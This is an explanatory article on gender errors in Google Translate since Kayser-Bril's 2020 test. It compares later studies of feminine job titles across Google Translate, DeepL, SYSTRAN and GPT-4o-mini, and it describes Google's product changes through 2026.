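The annual meeting adopted the advice a year later. ACL-IJCNLP 2021's *Reviewing Advice*, adapted in part from the EMNLP post, lists work on a language other than English among "often invalid bases for rejecting a paper", and the organisers asked reviewers not to use it as a primary ground. They said they were responding to reviews that authors had shared on social media, so some reviewers had probably rejected papers for this reason. But the advice covers all research on language technology, and a paper on machine translation nearly always involves a second language. The advice is therefore weak evidence on whether researchers neglected translation between, for instance, German and Polish.

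The charge against Google is strongest on engineering. Google built the system around English, so speakers of other languages got translations that lost genders and accumulated errors. The evidence points more to convenience than to the domination that "colonialism" suggests. Texts paired with English were the easiest to find, and using one bridge language took fewer resources than building thousands of direct pairs. The stereotypes come from the texts on which Google trained the system, including the French ones, rather than from optimising for English.

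## Later tests and changes to Google Translate, 2021 to 2026

Kayser-Bril tested job titles on their own and acknowledged that Google Translate might do better with longer texts. Later researchers tested whole sentences and found that, as late as 2025, it still used masculine forms for many women, while some other systems made this error much less often. Google has changed the service several times since 2021, but mostly to solve other problems.

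### Women's titles in whole sentences

Within a year of the article, *La traduction automatique neuronale et les biais de genre* (Marzi, 2021) compared how Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator translated job titles between French and Italian. Marzi chose 73 titles from the European Commission's list of occupations and put each into a short sentence, such as "Une ingénieure très intelligente est entrée dans la salle" (a very intelligent engineer entered the room). Each title appeared in both languages, in the feminine and the masculine, and with one adjective describing looks and another describing competence, for a total of 584 sentences.

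All three systems handled men well, with 93% to 97% of masculine titles correct whatever the adjective. The results for women were very different.

| Feminine titles translated correctly (%) | Google Translate | DeepL | Microsoft Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, French into Italian | 33 | 86 | 11 |
| Looks, Italian into French | 21 | 75 | 16 |
| Competence, French into Italian | 11 | 9 | 7 |
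| Competence, Italian into French | 18 | 8 | 11 |

In Marzi's test, Google Translate got 58% right on average across women and men, close to the 59% in Kayser-Bril's 2020 experiment. The match is partly luck, since the two tests differ in many ways. But Marzi used 73 occupations, compared with Kayser-Bril's 11, so an unlucky choice of jobs is less likely to explain the 2020 result.

Marzi scored strictly, counting a translation as wrong if the job title was masculine, even when the article or participle was feminine. In some of these translations, an Italian reader could still tell that the person was a woman.

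The few errors with masculine titles were concentrated in a handful of jobs. All three systems translated the male nurse as a woman every time, in both directions and with both adjectives. "Un infirmier très beau" (a very handsome nurse) became "un'infermiera molto bella". Male beauticians became women in 83% of translations and male secretaries in 75%. The same three jobs also had very high scores in the feminine. This comparison, which Kayser-Bril's totals could not provide, points to a strong masculine default with a few stereotyped exceptions. His male nurse example was typical for that job, but most other masculine titles stayed masculine.

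The French sentence about the engineer marks her as a woman four times, in the article, noun, adjective and participle. Kayser-Bril had noticed that Google Translate sometimes got the gender right when nearby words were feminine, but it mostly failed on this sentence. Bridging through English would explain the failure, because "a very intelligent engineer entered the room" doesn't indicate the engineer's gender.

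Bridging might also explain why adjectives about looks helped. English speakers tend to call women "beautiful" and men "handsome", so these words can preserve a person's gender in an English sentence, while "intelligent" cannot. Marzi did not examine bridging and attributed the difference to stereotypes in the training data. Both could contribute, since a system has to associate "beautiful" with women before the word can help.

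### Inclusive French in German

A later study of French inclusive writing, a set of conventions for avoiding the generic masculine, closely parallels Kayser-Bril's opening example of the historians. In *Neural machine translation and a queer perspective on gender bias*, Chagas López, Hilß and Müller used Google Translate and DeepL to translate 48 French sentences into German. The sentences came from feminist websites and were published between September 2022 and May 2023. Most used a raised dot to add the feminine ending, as in "étudiant·e·s" (students), while others named women and men separately.

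Google Translate used a generic masculine in 60.5% of cases and DeepL in 28.3%. DeepL more often used neutral wording. For example, it translated "l'aîné-e" (the eldest) as "das älteste Kind" (the eldest child), while Google Translate used "der Älteste" (the eldest man or boy). Google Translate made 22 of the 23 job titles in the sentences masculine. The exception was "Europaabgeordnete" (members of the European Parliament), which has the same plural for women and men.

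Google Translate reduced "les sénateurs et les sénatrices" to "die Senatoren", dropping an explicit mention of women, as it had with the historians. The error is clearer in two other titles, which referred only to women. "Une magistrate professionnelle" (a professional judge) became the masculine "ein professioneller Richter", and "cheffes étoilées" (star chefs) became the masculine "Sterneköche". DeepL kept both feminine, with "Berufsrichterin" and "Sterneköchinnen". Two titles are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the error persisted after 2020 in real sentences and that another service could avoid it in the same sentences.

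Google Translate also made one error in the opposite direction, translating the gender-inclusive French phrase "un·e meilleur·e féministe" (a better feminist) into German as the feminine "einer besseren Feministin". Chagas López and colleagues attributed this to how often the feminine word occurs in the training texts.

### Google Translate and its rivals in 2025

In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) compared six systems on 288 German sentences adapted from WinoMT, an English test from 2019. Each sentence names two people of opposite gender and then refers to one of them with a pronoun. In one example, a female manager ("die Managerin") fires a male cleaner because she is angry. Google Translate translated "die Managerin" into Spanish as "el gerente", a male manager.

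Half of the sentences are about a woman and half about a man. Kappl used German employment figures to decide which jobs were stereotypically male or female. For instance, 77% of those in the managers' category are men, so a female manager counts as going against the stereotype.

Kappl scored the results using one program that matched each German word to its translation and others that identified the person's gender from the noun and its article. When the programs could not determine a gender, she counted the translation as wrong. This makes the systems look worse than they are, so she also calculated accuracy without those cases, which the table gives in brackets.

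| Correct gender from German (%) | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 66.8 (78.0) | 64.2 (73.0) | 52.0 (65.8) |
| Microsoft Translator | 62.0 (72.7) | 69.2 (77.8) | 51.8 (63.8) |
| Amazon Translate | 72.7 (83.2) | 68.0 (76.2) | 58.9 (76.2) |
| DeepL | 83.1 (89.7) | 83.3 (92.5) | 61.9 (81.2) |
| SYSTRAN | 94.1 (96.8) | 80.6 (87.0) | 70.9 (82.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 (99.0) | 89.4 (94.9) | 75.5 (87.4) |

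The correction matters most for Italian, where about one in five of Google's translations was unreadable. Excluding the unreadable cases also changes some comparisons. DeepL's gap behind SYSTRAN in Italian, for example, falls from nine points to one. Google's position hardly changes. It is close to Microsoft and well behind DeepL, SYSTRAN and GPT-4o-mini on either measure.

Google Translate scored higher on men than on women in all three languages, by about 12 F1 points in Spanish and French and 26 in Italian. It was also 14 to 16 percentage points more accurate when the person's gender fitted the stereotype for the job. The test therefore found both a masculine default and stereotyping, as WinoMT had in 2019.

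SYSTRAN combines grammatical rules with statistics, and Kappl suggests that the rules may help it keep gender in French, Italian and Spanish. The rules are not enough in every language, since its accuracy fell below 40% in Russian and Ukrainian. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI, did best in all seven target languages. By early 2025, it could keep the gender of nearly everyone in such sentences when translating into Spanish and French.

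Kappl concludes that the errors come from the models and their training data, because the German source is not ambiguous. This does not account for bridging, or translating through English. In English, her example becomes "The manager fired the cleaner because she was mad", where "she" could be either person because the German noun's gendered ending is lost. Google Translate then has to work out whom the pronoun refers to, as it does in WinoMT.

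If that is what happened, its scores from German should resemble its scores from English. The French scores are similar, at 64.2% from German in 2025 and 63.6% from English in 2019. For Spanish and Italian, the later scores from German are 12 to 14 points higher. Better models might explain that increase even if the German endings never reached the second step. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kappl used a small part of WinoMT and had more unreadable cases than earlier studies.

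*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* raises an objection to WinoMT that also applies here. In Kappl's sentences, both the noun and the pronoun identify the manager as a woman, so the correct translation "la gerente" does not show which of them the system used.

### Comparing the results with 2020

Kappl's 66.8% for Spanish and Kayser-Bril's 59% are not evidence that Google Translate improved, because the two tests used different sets of occupations and language pairs. Kayser-Bril's figure covers 20 combinations of five languages, including Polish, while Kappl translated only from German and not into Polish.

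The difference in scoring may matter even more. Kayser-Bril accepted common-gender nouns as correct, and AlgorithmWatch corrected its results by hand. Kappl's software labelled common-gender nouns neutral, which lowers the score because it matches neither "male" nor "female". Her sentences also contain a pronoun that can help a system translate correctly, and a second person of the opposite gender, whose presence can cause errors.

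In each test, half of the people are men, so a system that made everyone masculine would score about 50%. Google's 52.0% for Italian is barely above that, though the unreadable cases lower the score. To find out whether the service has improved, someone would have to run Kayser-Bril's 440 phrases again. AlgorithmWatch published the code and data, but none of the three later studies used them.

Full sentences are closer to what people translate, and they show which clues a system can use. Marzi's sentences had feminine articles, adjectives and participles but no pronoun, and Google Translate lost the feminine gender in most of them. Kappl's had a pronoun, and Google Translate favored men by a much smaller margin. Bridging through English would produce this pattern, because English keeps "she" and drops the other clues. Isolated phrases such as "die Präsidentin" contain no other gender clues,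 so they test directly whether the system carries over the gender of the title.

### Sentences that leave the gender open

Two studies from March 2026 include newer models, but they mainly concern gender ambiguity.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* used 1,827 sentences in Basque and compared their Spanish and French translations with employment figures from the Basque Country. It found a preference for masculine titles in every system. The most extreme case was housekeeper, where 96.5% of workers are women. In Spanish, the systems used the masculine at about 24 times men's share of the job, or in roughly 85% of translations. Nurse was the only job that several models consistently made mostly feminine.

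The systems' choices of gender partly reflected who does which job. The correlation between those choices and the employment figures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.39 for Google Translate in Spanish and 0.49 for GPT 5. The masculine default had a much stronger effect. The researchers tested the version of Google Translate that Google sells to software developers, which may differ from the one on its website.

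In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) found a similar imbalance in English-to-Italian translations by two other models, TowerLLM and mBART. They did not test Google Translate. Where the English did not specify a person's gender but the Italian translation did, TowerLLM used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, and mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times.

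The same sentences also stated some people's gender, and the models lost that information far less often. When the English identified a person as a woman and the Italian marked gender, TowerLLM used the masculine in 8 of 112 cases and mBART in 25 of 113. A model can evidently keep stated genders fairly well and still use the masculine nearly every time the gender is unstated.

Neither study tested translation between two languages with grammatical gender, so Kappl's is the most recent of these tests to measure the fault that Kayser-Bril reported. She ran it before Google added its newest models to Translate.

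### What Google changed

In June 2021, Google released a set of translated Wikipedia biographies for measuring translation errors that depend on context. Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, explains that translation systems usually translated one sentence at a time. If a Spanish text named Marie Curie in its first sentence and left out the pronoun in the second, the English version might continue with "He received the Nobel Prize". Unlike the fixes of 2018 and 2020, this work addressed cases where an earlier sentence states the gender.

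The set has 126 biographies, one of a woman and one of a man for each of nine occupations in seven regions. It also has 12 texts about rock bands and sports teams, to catch models that give a gender to things without one. Context-aware models made 67% fewer errors than earlier models when translating into English. Stella does not give the starting rate, which was also missing from Google's "bias reduction" figures of 2020.

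The biographies are in English, Spanish and German, and every translation is to or from English. If Google still translates between other languages through English, better pronouns in the English text could also improve translations of longer articles between those languages, but not of a job title that stands alone.

Google has also expanded gender-specific translations since 2020. According to a Google help page in June 2026, Translate offered both feminine and masculine versions for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, with more languages "coming soon". The feature still applied only to gender-neutral text, so a phrase like "the developer" could qualify if Google supported the language pair, but a title that already identifies a woman could not.

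A bigger change came on 12 December 2025, when Google began using Gemini, its family of large language models, for text in Translate. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, presents the change as an improvement for idioms, slang and local expressions, and does not mention gender. Google introduced it first in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including German and Spanish. In an early check, reported in *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool*, the German technology news site heise online found the new translations on the Google Translate website but not yet in search.

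GPT-4o-mini's results give some reason to expect that a large language model would keep gender better. But the launch covered only language pairs that include English, and using Gemini to translate first into English and then into another language could still lose the gender of "die Präsidentin".

In February 2026, Google added alternative translations to the app in the same two countries, with a button that explains the options and another for follow-up questions. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) describes them as help with idioms and tone. Someone could presumably use the follow-up button to ask whether "il presidente" is a woman, but only if they already suspected a mistake. In September 2026, *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* (Kapur, 2026) announced an update to live audio.

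Google does not say in any of these announcements whether it still bridges between European languages. In *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, Yao (2026) counts almost 250 languages and more than 60,000 possible pairs, but that is roughly the number of pairs that 250 languages can form, and it does not show whether Google translates each pair directly. The explanation Google gave AlgorithmWatch in 2020 may therefore be out of date, and there is no newer one.

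Yao also lists the most common language pairs, all of which start from English. English to Spanish is first, followed by others such as English to Indonesian, Portuguese and Arabic. More than a billion people a month ask Google for translations, so even a minor pair has many users, but most of the demand is evidently not for German to Italian.

### The article's reception

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists Kayser-Bril's article as the last of ten reports under incident 59, "Gender Biases in Google Translate". The others include news stories about biased word associations, an article on Turkish pronouns and coverage of Google's 2018 fix.

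The database's reviewers recorded an intangible harm but no tangible one. They were not assessing Kayser-Bril's experiment, because their notes describe earlier research on bias in language systems and date the incident to 2016 or 2017. Grouping the reports also hides the difference between guessing a gender that the source text doesn't specify and losing one that it does. A reader who sees the 2018 fix followed by his article could easily conclude that the fix had failed, when it was never meant for titles like "die Präsidentin".

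There is no documented sign that the article influenced later research or Google's product. Marzi, Kappl, and Chagas López and colleagues all examine the same fault but do not cite the article. Google does not mention it in any of the announcements from 2021 to 2026 described here.
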